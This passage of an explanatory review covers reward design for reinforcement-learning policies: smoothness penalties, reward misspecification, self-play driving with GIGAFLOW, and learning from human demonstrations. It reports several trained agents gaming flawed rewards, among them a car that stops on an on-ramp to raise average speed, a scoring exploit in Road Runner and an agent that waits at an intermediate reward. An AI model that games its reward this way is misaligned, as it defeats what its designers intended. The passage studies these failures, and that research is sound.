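
The table gives the squared value for the last setting, before weighting. The higher-order penalties are zero for a steady turn, but for constant switching they are much larger than the first-order penalty.

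The third-order penalty gave the smoothest control on all four simulated tasks. It cut the researchers' measure of jerkiness by 79% for a running robot and 77% for a hopping one. But the reward fell by about 30% on both tasks, a large drop that Ahmed and colleagues describe as modest. On a simulated moon landing, the reward rose slightly. They used the same weight, 0.1, for all three penalties, which makes the third-order penalty 16 times as large as the first-order one when the control switches constantly, as the table shows. A heavier first-order penalty might have achieved some of the same smoothness.

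Ahmed and colleagues then applied the method to heating and ventilation in a simulated two-zone building, using a model fitted to data from a real building. They report 60% fewer switching events but do not give the counts. They infer the energy savings from other research on frequent switching instead of measuring them.

*Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) penalised changes in the fans of a simulated seven-zone office, where each fan has four settings from off to high. One version of the penalty grows in proportion to the change, d, and the other grows as ln(1 + d). The logarithmic version is meant to tolerate occasional large adjustments, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the other rewards early in training. But it gives a single jump from off to high a penalty of 1.39, and going up one setting at a time a total penalty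 of 2.08, so it discourages frequent switching but favours abrupt switching.

Their controller changed the fan settings less than any other they tested, scoring 6.86 on their measure of fluctuation, about 18% below the next smoothest at 8.37. The 47.3% reduction they report in their summary is not measured against the next smoothest controller. Their controller also predicted the building's future temperature, so the penalty can't account for all of the smoothness.

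### Learning first and smoothing later

A smoothness penalty causes the least trouble once a policy has learned to earn reward, so Ahn and colleagues raise the penalty gradually in a method they call CATS. The method adds the squared difference between the policy's consecutive outputs to the training loss. The weight on this term starts at zero and increases linearly to its final value, so the policy can experiment almost freely early in training.

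Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average, where a lower score means smoother control. On one four-legged robot, the score fell by 91% while the return more than doubled. Since a much smoother policy did better, most of the original policy's switching can't have been necessary for its return.

Increasing the penalty gradually seems to have helped. With one of the algorithms, the four-legged robot earned 3,656 points without a penalty. A constant penalty at the final weight reduced this to 2,572, while the gradual one raised it to 4,251. There was still a trade-off, because the constant penalty produced the smoother policy. Ahn and colleagues also chose the final weight for each task partly by checking that the return stayed close to or above the original. The good returns are therefore partly due to careful tuning, which a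 designer would have to repeat for a new machine.

Ahn and colleagues suggest why penalising changes in action over time might help with sensor noise, even though noise can disturb the input in any direction. If two situations can both lead to the same next situation, the penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action that comes next, and so towards each other. Similar situations often have similar futures, so the policy becomes less sensitive to small differences between them. In tests with added noise, the policies trained with CATS remained smoother than the originals and earned more reward.

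The researchers also tested their policies on a real robot arm, which had to reach a point and stay within 10 centimetres of it for a second. The ordinary policy always succeeded in simulation, but on the real arm it succeeded on only 8% of the 36 targets because it oscillated too much to stay in place. The policy trained with CATS succeeded on 72%. When the arm had to stay within 5 centimetres, the ordinary policy succeeded on 3% and the CATS policy on 17%. In a second task, placing a cube on a table, CATS succeeded in five of ten trials and the ordinary policy in four, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers tested only one policy per method, but the gap at 10 centimetres is large and is the best evidence here that smoothing can matter outside a simulator.

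### Smoothing the critic

Lee and colleagues add three penalties to the critic's training and do not modify the actor. Two discourage sudden changes in the slope of the critic's estimates, between neighbouring situations and between consecutive moments. The third keeps the peaks of those estimates from becoming flat, because flat peaks would make the best action more sensitive again.

In tests with one actor-critic algorithm on six simulated tasks, the method produced smoother control than three methods that penalise the actor directly. On the walking task, the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell from 1.99 to 1.27, and the return rose from 4,834 to 5,563. Without the third penalty, the return on the same task was 4,648, slightly lower than with no smoothing at all.

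*POISE* replaces these separate penalties with a single one. The penalty depends on how far the critic's best action would move and how much estimated value the policy would lose by keeping the old action. With the same algorithm and tasks, *POISE* lowered the smoothness score by an average factor of 5.9, compared with 2.2 for the method of Lee and colleagues. The return was 11% lower on the hopping task and 14% higher for the four-legged robot. All tests were in simulation, with at most eight controls.

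The same experiments show that the effect on performance is uncertain. Lee and colleagues had reported that their method raised the return on the hopping task from 3,056 to 3,305, but in the new comparison the return fell from 3,595 to 2,840. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, whose results differed widely. The method consistently improved smoothness in both sets of experiments, but its effect on return may vary from one set of training runs to the next.

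### The price of a direct remedy

Smoothing can reduce reward, as Ahmed and colleagues found with losses of 30%, and a badly timed penalty can prevent learning. It can also slow training. CATS lengthened training by about 20% in one test, the smallest increase among the six methods compared, and a designer still has to choose a weight that suits the machine. Smoothness can instead come from human recordings, although some of these also contain switching.

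Fast switching is unusually easy to penalise. A program can detect it from the sequence of actions alone, without any information about roads, passengers or other drivers, and the formula fits on one line. Engineers had also seen the problem many times before they wrote the formula, which is not true of every failure. But a penalty on switching does not prevent other failures. For example, a car that reverses smoothly all the way to its destination incurs almost no penalty.

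## Why can designers not list every failure in advance?

A designer who sees a car reverse to its goal can add a penalty for reversing, and if the car then drives in the oncoming lane, she can penalise that too. Adding and tuning reward terms by hand until the policy behaves as wanted is called *reward engineering*. It works on failures that somebody has already seen, but for a task as varied as driving, she probably can't list every failure before training begins, because training can produce far more behaviours than she can imagine.

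### Picturing and searching

A designer usually judges a reward by imagining several ways to do the task and checking that the better ones score higher. The average-speed reward that Laidlaw and colleagues tested in simulated traffic passes this check because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

In their simulation, an on-ramp joins a highway, and a car controlled by the trained policy stopped on the ramp and stayed there. This trapped the cars behind it, but the highway traffic kept its speed because it no longer had to make room for merging cars. A hypothetical example shows how this raises the reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and five on the ramp. If the five merge, all 25 might slow to 22 metres per second. If the five stay on the ramp, 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and five at zero, which gives an average of 24. The reward doesn't measure whether the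 five cars reach their destinations.

A designer has little reason to imagine a car parking on a ramp to improve the highway's average speed, because no human driver does this. But a training algorithm starts from almost random actions, so it is not limited to what people do.

Tests on a weaker policy may not reveal the problem either. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments and scored them by the true reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward dropped, and in four the behaviour changed suddenly as the model's capacity grew. A designer could therefore see good behaviour from a small network and find the failure only after moving to a larger one. The other four cases show that a flawed reward can be harmless. Because the researchers chose the flaws, these results can't be used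 to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

The same paper sorts the flaws into three types. A reward can use a different measure for the same idea, such as speed instead of journey time. It can measure the right thing over too small an area. It can also include all the right things but give them the wrong relative weights, which a designer who only looks for missing items would not notice.

Better training methods can also expose new behaviour under an old reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a simulated running body that many researchers had used for years. In 2021, a new training run produced a cartwheeling motion that outperformed earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

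### One rule at a time

When a designer penalises one improper behaviour, training moves the policy to the behaviour with the next-highest return. In the earlier example, the goal is behind the car, the reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99. The times below are invented.

| Way of reaching the goal | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse all the way | 40 | 0.669 |
| Turn round through somebody's front garden | 60 | 0.547 |
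| Make a U-turn in front of approaching cars | 70 | 0.495 |
| Wait, then turn round properly | 90 | 0.405 |

If designers penalise reversing heavily enough, the car drives through a garden instead. If they also penalise leaving the road, it makes a dangerous U-turn. The proper turn becomes the best choice only when they add a third rule.

In this example, the process ends as soon as an acceptable drive has the highest return. A single rule can remove an enormous number of bad drives at once, as a penalty for leaving the road covers every garden in the city, so the number of possible drives doesn't make the list impossible to finish. The difficulty is that the designer can't see the table. She learns what comes next by training another policy and watching it, and she may stop too early if she watches too few drives.

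Sisask and colleagues are partway through this process in Tartu. Their penalty for crossing a red-light line led one policy to drive round the end of the line, through the oncoming lane. They now suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. That would close this route, but a policy might still cut across a petrol station on the corner, if the map has one. In early experiments, their cars also took sharp curves faster than any real car could. The researchers fixed this by limiting the friction between tyres and road in the simulator, rather than by adding a reward term.

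### Rules that interfere with each other

Rules that look harmless on their own can cause trouble in combination. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, trained a simulated racing car to imitate human drivers from camera images, and added a reward for behaviour they wanted to encourage. In one case they set the reward for avoiding collisions too high, and the car turned repeatedly when it came up behind another car, because turning increased friction and slowed it sharply.

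This policy could brake, and Li and colleagues don't explain why it steered instead. One possible reason is that the human drivers rarely braked hard but steered all the time, so braking would have made the car look less like them. If so, neither objective alone would have produced the weaving. The case is an anecdote with a video and no measurements, and the policy was learning from human data as well as from a reward. But it is a good example of a failure that a designer would struggle to predict from the rules, because "avoid collisions" is an uncontroversial rule and only its weight was wrong.

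An extra reward did help in another experiment by the same researchers, where rewarding the car for driving faster increased the average distance it covered by 9%, to slightly more than the human driver's.

Designers often add a reward for something useful on the way to the goal, such as reaching the correct lane before a turn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward of this kind can ruin a policy. In its main example, an agent gets M points for reaching a final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance. The designer mistakenly adds M/20 points for each step at an intermediate stage. Suppose M is 100 and each round trip to the final goal takes 200 steps. Going for the goal earns an average of 0.5 points per step, but waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5, so the best policy under this reward waits there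 and never reaches the goal.

The proof depends on the final goal being rare and on the agent being able to collect a reward repeatedly, as the boat did when it circled its targets. Rewarding the intermediate stage only once would avoid the problem, provided the designer recognises the problem beforehand.

### What the proofs assume

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximises an objective containing only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another.

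Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because these are easier to measure. With starting values chosen to make the arithmetic simple, the system goes through these stages:

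| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective and the total value rise together up to the middle row. After that, the objective keeps rising, but the total value falls below its starting level.

When the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at its minimum. To prove this, suppose one were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. That would improve the objective, so the state was not final.

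How much harm this does depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the attribute can fall far enough and the problem meets one further condition. Roughly, the condition is that every attribute stays within finite bounds while the total value is above a fixed level.

Driving satisfies these assumptions only in part. Comfort and the room left for cyclists compete with speed, and many other items on Knox and colleagues' list of good driving attributes probably do too. A reward for fast arrival that omits these attributes should reduce them. But friction limits how hard a car can brake or turn, which also limits how uncomfortable a passenger can get. And some omitted attributes don't compete with anything. A car gains no time by driving a straight route in reverse, so reversing only earns the same reward as driving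 forwards, and the proof gives no reason to expect it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that outcomes improve if the person can change the objective at regular intervals in response to what the machine has done. In their model, this produces value even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine. They conclude that people should treat reward design as a continuing process. This supports designing rewards by trial and correction, as engineers already do, over writing the list once and never revising it.

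Skalse and colleagues study whether a reward can be safe against all such surprises. They call a stand-in reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. The request is unhackable if the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, but not if she asks only for the attic, because the robot would then choose the attic over the bedroom and kitchen together. In general, omitting things is safe only if all of them together matter less than any one thing on the list. A reward for driving that omits ten minor courtesies could fail this test, even if each courtesy matters very little.

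The result is much harsher for policies that choose actions with some probability, as most learned policies do. An invented example shows why:

| What the car does on the ramp | True value | Reward given |
|---|---|---|
| Stays there | 0 | 0 |
| Merges at a crawl | 1 | 9 |
| Merges smoothly | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses between staying and merging smoothly by a coin toss | 5 | 5 |

The reward ranks the first three options correctly. But a policy that moves from the coin toss to the crawl raises its reward from 5 to 9 and lowers the true value from 5 to 1. To prevent this, the designer would have to get the differences in reward between the options right, as well as their order.

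Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless. The result still holds when only policies that already score well are considered. For any finite set of policies, though, they show that other unhackable pairs of rewards always exist.

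They acknowledge that this standard is strict. A reward counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if the loss is tiny and training would never move from one to the other. Laidlaw and colleagues' test, which compares the trained policy with an ordinary way of behaving, is much easier to pass. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a carefully designed reward will fail in practice. The best evidence on that comes from a large driving experiment.

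### A list that mostly worked

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, put up to 150 road users on maps of synthetic towns, all controlled by one policy, and ran for the equivalent of 1.6 billion kilometres. The reward has nine terms:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
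| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination |
| Collision | a penalty of up to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | a penalty of up to 3 |
| Comfort | a penalty of up to 0.1 per step for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds |
| Lane | small rewards for staying straight and centred, and penalties for going against the lane |
| Speed | +0.0025 per second when moving faster than 2.5 metres per second along the lane |
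| Reversing | a penalty of 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Red light | a penalty of up to 1 for crossing the line |
| Time | a penalty of 0.000025 per second, except at a standstill |

The lane rewards are too small to give the car an incentive to stop in its lane. By the published formulas, a car that parked perfectly in the middle of its lane forever would collect a discounted total of about 0.2 points, compared with 1 for reaching a goal.

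Discouraging reversing took more than one rule. The penalty for it is between 0.000075 and 0.00225 per step of 0.3 seconds. With GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999, the earlier example of a goal behind the car needed a penalty of 0.0012 per step, so the milder penalties would not have been enough there. But the lane term also subtracts points for moving against the lane, and cars in the simulator can't reverse faster than 2 metres per second. That limit also happens to close a loophole in the speed reward, which, as published, depends on the car's speed and heading but not on whether it is in reverse. Without the limit, a car could have earned the reward by reversing quickly. In training, some agents used multi-point turns to reach a goal behind them, and others drove round the block.

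The designers also anticipated the effects of discounting at traffic lights. With steps of 0.3 seconds, waiting for 10 seconds reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%, and waiting for a minute reduces it by about 18%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training, so that a car heavily penalised for running them never had a reason to do so. They report that the policy also waited at the much longer lights that sometimes occurred in tests.

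Random variation among agents replaced some of the rules that the designers would otherwise have needed. Each agent received its own weights for most of the reward terms, so some drove cautiously, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. An agent had access to its own weights but not to those of other agents. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. A policy that relied on other drivers being polite and predictable would have crashed often. The designers did not have to foresee every bad habit that copies of a policy might develop among themselves, because the variation kept many of those habits from increasing the reward.

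One policy beat the best earlier specialist systems on three public driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It averaged 94.7 points in CARLA, against 88.3 for the best earlier system, and scored 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, which uses recorded traffic from four cities. In 44,097 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions. The researchers examined them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. With weights chosen for safety, it covered about 3 million kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself.

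It is less clear how human the driving looks. On a Waymo test that compares simulated traffic with recordings, the policy scored 0.62. The human recordings score 0.72 and cars that never move score 0.50, so the policy is only about halfway between stationary cars and the human recordings. It was weak on speed, scoring 0.26 on that component, against 0.56 for the recordings and at least 0.33 for every model in the comparison that had learned from human driving. A reward for arriving soon would explain part of the gap. *SPACeR*, published later in 2025, still lists divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for self-play in real traffic.

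All of these tests took place in simulation. Simple formulas controlled most of the other cars in the benchmarks, so the results don't show how the policy would behave around human drivers who react to it.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. Cornelisse and colleagues describe reward engineering as labour-intensive, domain-specific and brittle, and cite this reward's nine individually tuned terms as their example. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers, and both descriptions are fair. Nine terms are few for a task as complicated as driving, but the policy also depended on carefully chosen weights, a speed limit in reverse and short red lights. Cusumano-Towner's team trained many policies, watched videos of their crashes and fixed the simulator faults they found. These included gaps in the road surface less than a millimetre wide, which nobody had listed in advance.

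Designers cannot list every way a driving policy might fail, but GIGAFLOW is good evidence that they may not need to. The list only has to be long enough that acceptable driving earns the highest reward, and that may be possible for a single domain with enough simulation and many rounds of correction. Driving is also a favourable case because lawmakers and engineers have spent a century writing down what drivers must not do, and designers can start from their work. They would have much less to start from with a new kind of machine.

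Even for driving, experts disagree about which failures belong on the list. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan doesn't penalise it, and because nuPlan rewards progress and penalises hard braking, running a red light can raise the score.

### Copying the list

A good list should still work when somebody else uses it. Sisask and colleagues trained their Tartu policies with reward terms similar to GIGAFLOW's, also with random weights, but their two policies scored only 29 and 30 points on CARLA's public test routes, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. The gap may also have other causes, since their networks were about a tenth of the size and were trained on far less simulated driving and never on CARLA's maps.

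The difference at red lights is harder to explain. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, both teams modelled and penalised red lights in much the same way and limited them to 10 seconds. Yet the Tartu policy learned to drive round the stop line, while GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few lights. Apparently a rule that works in one training run can be exploited in another. Sisask and colleagues were also unsure what GIGAFLOW's stop-line rule was, because they found conflicting statements about it in the paper.

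The Tartu reward penalises collisions but contains nothing about giving way at a crosswalk. Human drivers would recognise some of the resulting policy's behaviour as courteous, but pedestrians couldn't rely on it. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting to cross, the policy stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind her in 71%, and drove across in front of her in the remaining 15%.

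Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past someone who is waiting to cross, which would be fairly easy to write. They have not found a general way to write the rule for stop lines. A program can measure the positions and speeds of two cars, but whether one of them yielded depends on what each would have done without the other. A car that waits at the line may be giving way, or it may just be slow. Most drivers can tell the difference, but few could define it. For this kind of behaviour, Sisask and colleagues propose combining self-play with recordings of people driving.

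## What does starting from human demonstrations do?

The simplest way to combine human recordings with reinforcement learning is to clone a policy from the recordings and then train it further using only reward. This second stage starts from the cloned policy's weights, which researchers call an *initialisation*.

Cloning alone is often not enough. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. Their cloned policies usually failed. The hammer policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. It was still a much better starting point than a random policy.

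### Reaching the reward early

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy has already tried. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with five possible actions of which one is right, and the only reward comes at the end. A policy that acts at random completes the task about once in 95 trillion attempts. A policy cloned from human demonstrations that picks the right action 90% of the time completes it in 12% of attempts, so it has successes to learn from almost immediately.

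Demonstrations had the same effect on the robot hand. Policies trained from scratch and rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded at moving the ball, hammering or opening the door. When Rajeswaran and colleagues used 25 demonstrations per task, their policies reached a 90% success rate on all four tasks after three to six hours of simulated practice.

Starting from human demonstrations can also supply a strategy that helps only when carried out in full. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which describes AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II. A policy that fights well with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them. Building and using aircraft well takes thousands of steps in the right order, which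 random experiments are very unlikely to produce but human players already carry out.

### Strategies that the search never tries

The same arithmetic makes a long run of odd behaviour unlikely. In the earlier example of a goal behind the car, reversing takes 40 steps, while turning round takes 50 and driving back another 40. If a cloned policy reverses with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of earlier steps, it will reverse all the way once in 10⁸⁰ attempts.

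The policy can't easily learn the trick in stages either. If it reverses for ten steps and then turns round, it arrives after 10 + 50 + 30 steps, which is 90 again. The return improves only when the car reverses the whole way, so training doesn't reinforce shorter stretches of reversing. A policy that starts out choosing forward or reverse with equal probability is also unlikely to produce this particular drive. Its chance is about one in a trillion, but a trillion is much closer to the number of steps in a large training run.

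### Why the effect can fade

This protection is weaker when the goal is close. If the goal is only two steps behind the car, the cloned policy will back into it once in 10,000 attempts and save 50 steps. Training then makes reversing more likely in that situation. Because a network responds similarly to similar situations, reversing may also become more likely when the goal is three steps behind, then four. A training run of billions of steps is long enough for reversing to spread this way, and nothing in the reward favours the human way of driving.

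A simple model shows how long a human start can delay a foreign habit. Suppose the policy chooses between a human way and a foreign way of doing the task, one adjustable number sets the odds, and the foreign way earns D more. If p is the probability of the foreign way, and training follows the average slope of the return, p grows at a rate proportional to

D × p² × (1 − p)²

Some algorithms, including the one that trained the robot hand, use the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of each update by how much the policy's behaviour changes instead of how much its adjustable numbers change. The simplest form of the natural gradient makes p grow in proportion to D × p × (1 − p). The table gives the training time until the policy chooses the foreign way half the time. The units are arbitrary, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

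| Starting probability of the foreign way | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 9.2 |

If the foreign way is ten times rarer at the start, the policy takes roughly ten times as long to adopt it with the ordinary gradient, but only a fixed amount of time longer with the natural gradient. The policy eventually adopts it under either gradient, unless it is so rare that the policy never samples it.

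When D is zero, however, training doesn't push the policy in either direction on average. The human habit can then last indefinitely, apart from random drift. Starting from a cloned policy therefore works best for the ties described earlier, such as which side to pass a stopped van on. It protects much less against haste, which discounting always favours.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) give a simple example of fading in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*. In their grid world, an agent could reach its goal by a short path or a long one, and the demonstrations used only the long one. Two learning methods both copied the long path at first. Once they could practise, the method that learned from reward alone switched to the short path, while the method that kept a penalty for departing from the demonstrations stayed on the long one. Gao and colleagues count the switch as a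 success because the demonstrations were worse than they needed to be, but it would be a failure for a designer who wanted the long path for reasons missing from the reward.

### Losing the skill as well

A cloned policy can also lose its skill when reinforcement learning begins. In a driving game, Gao and colleagues used a cloned network's outputs as the initial estimates of the return from each action. Performance dropped sharply as soon as reinforcement learning began. This is not very surprising, because cloning uses no reward, so the outputs were not estimates of return.

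Actor-critic methods have a similar problem. Cloning trains the actor but leaves the critic with random estimates, which probably push the actor away from what it has learned. In 2020, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, therefore trained both networks on human recordings before any practice. They also kept a *cloning loss*, a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's action and the human's, throughout training. They then removed parts of the method one at a time on a simulated moon landing:

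| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full method | 262 |
| No training on the recordings before practice | 253 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 153 |
| Cloning only | −49 |
| Cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57 |
| Full method without the cloning loss | −106 |

Cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. In the full method, pretraining on the recordings made the policy better at first and quicker to improve, but the policy without pretraining caught up after several hundred thousand steps.

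The version without the cloning loss did about as well as the full method early on and then deteriorated, with several collapses. It still trained on the human recordings, which supplied a quarter of every batch. The figures are averages of only three training runs, and the one for this version is very uncertain, with a standard error of 197. They also measure how well the craft landed, not whether it flew like a human pilot. The next section discusses keeping a loss term of this kind throughout training.

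### Recordings in the replay buffer

Many algorithms store the policy's past attempts in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so each attempt can be used many times. Designers can also add human recordings to this buffer.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this for 42 Atari video games. Deep Q-learning trains a single network to estimate the return from each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Their version works as follows:

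1. A person plays each game between three and twelve times, and the recordings go into the buffer.
2. The network trains on the recordings alone for 750,000 updates.
3. The policy starts to play, and its own experience fills the rest of the buffer.
4. When the buffer is full, new experience replaces the policy's old experience but never the human recordings.

The human player never tries most of the available actions, so when the network trains on the recordings, nothing corrects its estimates for those actions, and some will be far too high by chance. Hester and colleagues therefore added a loss that reaches zero only when the estimate for the human's action is at least 0.8 above the estimate for every other action. If the human's action has an estimate of 5.0 and another has 4.9, the loss is 4.9 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 0.7, and training widens the gap. The network keeps training on this loss during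 play, but only for situations in the recordings.

The method scored higher than the same kind of algorithm without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games during the first million steps. On average, the algorithm without demonstrations needed 83 million steps to catch up. Two simpler methods, which used recordings in the buffer but had no loss term for imitating them, did worse on both games where Hester and colleagues compared the methods.

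In Road Runner, starting from human demonstrations may have done little to make the policy play like a human. Hester and colleagues note that trained agents usually find a way to exploit the game's scoring that looks very different from human play. Their best human game scored 20,200 points, while the policy trained with demonstrations averaged 50,200 and the one trained without them averaged 51,688. The paper does not say that the policy trained with demonstrations used the exploit, but its score strongly suggests it, being two and a half times the best human's and close to the other policy's. If so, it did this even though the recordings stayed in the buffer and the imitation loss stayed on. Road Runner had the fewest recorded steps of any game, 5,574, and an exploit could easily lead to situations that the recordings didn't cover.

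### The robot hand's manners

The best-known reports of demonstrations improving how a policy moves come from robot hands. When Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their hand without demonstrations, they had to write detailed rewards to guide it through each task. The resulting policies completed the tasks but moved strangely. One picked up a ball with its fingers in what the researchers call a socially unacceptable position, another held a hammer in an unnatural grip, and a third used its wrist oddly to unlatch a door.

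With demonstrations, the movements looked human. The method starts from a cloned policy, and each later update combines two pushes. One makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other makes the demonstrated actions more likely, with a weight of

w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A

Here k is the number of updates so far, and A is the largest amount by which any recent action did better than expected. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every 14 updates. Rajeswaran and colleagues let it shrink because the demonstrations are a good guide early on but could limit a policy once it is as good as the demonstrator.

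| Task | Hours without demonstrations | Hours with demonstrations | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the ball | 98 | 5.8 | 17 times |
| Hammering | 50 | 6.1 | 8 times |
| Opening the door | 16.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 times |
| Turning the pen | 96 | 3.3 | 29 times |

The paper's headline speed-up of up to 30 times applies only to the pen task. The researchers recorded the demonstrations for that task from a policy they had already trained by reinforcement learning, because people found it too hard to turn a virtual pen they couldn't feel. For the tasks with human demonstrations, the speed-up was between 3.5 and 17 times.

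The evidence that demonstrations make movement more natural is much weaker. The researchers judged naturalness by eye, from pictures and video, and say that it is hard to measure. The policies also differed in their rewards, since those trained without demonstrations had detailed rewards and the others were rewarded only for finishing. Some of the odd movements may have come from the detailed rewards. Using the same method, *From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022) reports a similar contrast for opening a door, also observed from pictures. The policy trained with demonstrations grasped the handle, while the one trained on reward alone pressed on it hard and dragged the door open by friction.

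These experiments also don't show that the natural movements would have lasted with further training. On the ball task, the policy trained with demonstrations reached 90% success after 52 updates, compared with 880 for the policy trained without them. At 52 updates, the factor that scales the weight on the demonstrations was still at 7% of its initial value. The policy may have looked human at that point only because it had too little training to develop stranger movements.

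### AlphaStar

AlphaStar used human games in several ways, and Vinyals and colleagues tested what each contributed. They cloned a policy from recorded human games and started reinforcement learning from it. During that training, they penalised the policy when its action probabilities departed from those of the cloned one. They could also give it a summary of a human player's strategy in one game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings, and reward it for following that strategy.

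The tests used a simplified version of the training, with one map and one of the game's three races. The researchers rated the results on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
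| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the policy was weaker than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. Starting from the cloned policy made it far stronger, but nearly all of that gain was present before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added 84 points, enough to beat the cloned policy in about 62% of games. The penalty added another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the policy trained without it.

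Vinyals and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy exploring the full range of human play. This suggests that the influence of the human starting point faded during training, and that losing it made the policy weaker. A policy that drifts away from the human strategies it began with stops practising them and may never rediscover them. The ratings measure only strength, so they don't show how human any of these policies looked.

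### Learning faster or acting more human

Demonstrations can affect training speed and human-like behaviour very differently, even in the same policy, though papers often present the two benefits together. In Road Runner, demonstrations gave the policy a long head start but probably made no lasting change to how it behaved. A designer who wants human behaviour needs the human influence to last, whereas one who only wants speed can let it fade once the policy is competent, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did on purpose.

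Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) made this distinction explicitly in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* and measured both sides of it. At Toyota Research Institute, they trained a policy to drive a detailed simulation of a Lexus racing car around the Fuji Speedway, so that it could test changes to the car in place of a professional driver. The policy had to handle four versions of the car with different tyre grip. Its reward was mainly the distance covered along the track, with penalties for leaving the track, sliding the tyres too much and moving the controls faster than the human driver ever had.

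The policy trained on reward alone was faster than a professional driver in all four versions. Its lap time averaged 96.69 seconds across the four, compared with 98.35 seconds for the professional's best laps. It also braked later and harder than the professional, kept closer to the inside of the corners and slowed to a lower minimum speed.

Subosits and colleagues first tried to make the policy more human by keeping the professional's laps permanently in a separate replay buffer and mixing samples from them into every training batch. The policy's actions and path became only marginally more similar to the human's, even as they added more human samples, and too high a share of these samples quickly made training unstable.

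The likely reason is that the policy isn't trained to copy the laps in a replay buffer. The critic can learn from a recorded lap how much reward followed the human's braking, but training still favours another way of braking if it seems to earn more. The policy can therefore learn from human laps that human driving is slower.

The researchers then added an *imitation loss*, which rises when the policy gives a low probability to the action the human took in a recorded situation. Others usually reduce the weight of this kind of loss during training, but these researchers kept it constant because they wanted the policy to stay similar to the human. In separate experiments, they also subtracted reward when the car strayed from the human's average path, and subtracted more where the human was most consistent.

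| Training | Log-likelihood of human actions | Deviation from human path | Average lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −5.88 | 85,804 | 96.69 |
| Imitation loss | 4.62 | 86,405 | 96.75 |
| Imitation loss and human laps in the buffer | 4.95 | 89,732 | 96.72 |
| Path penalty | −1.09 | 508 | 96.42 |
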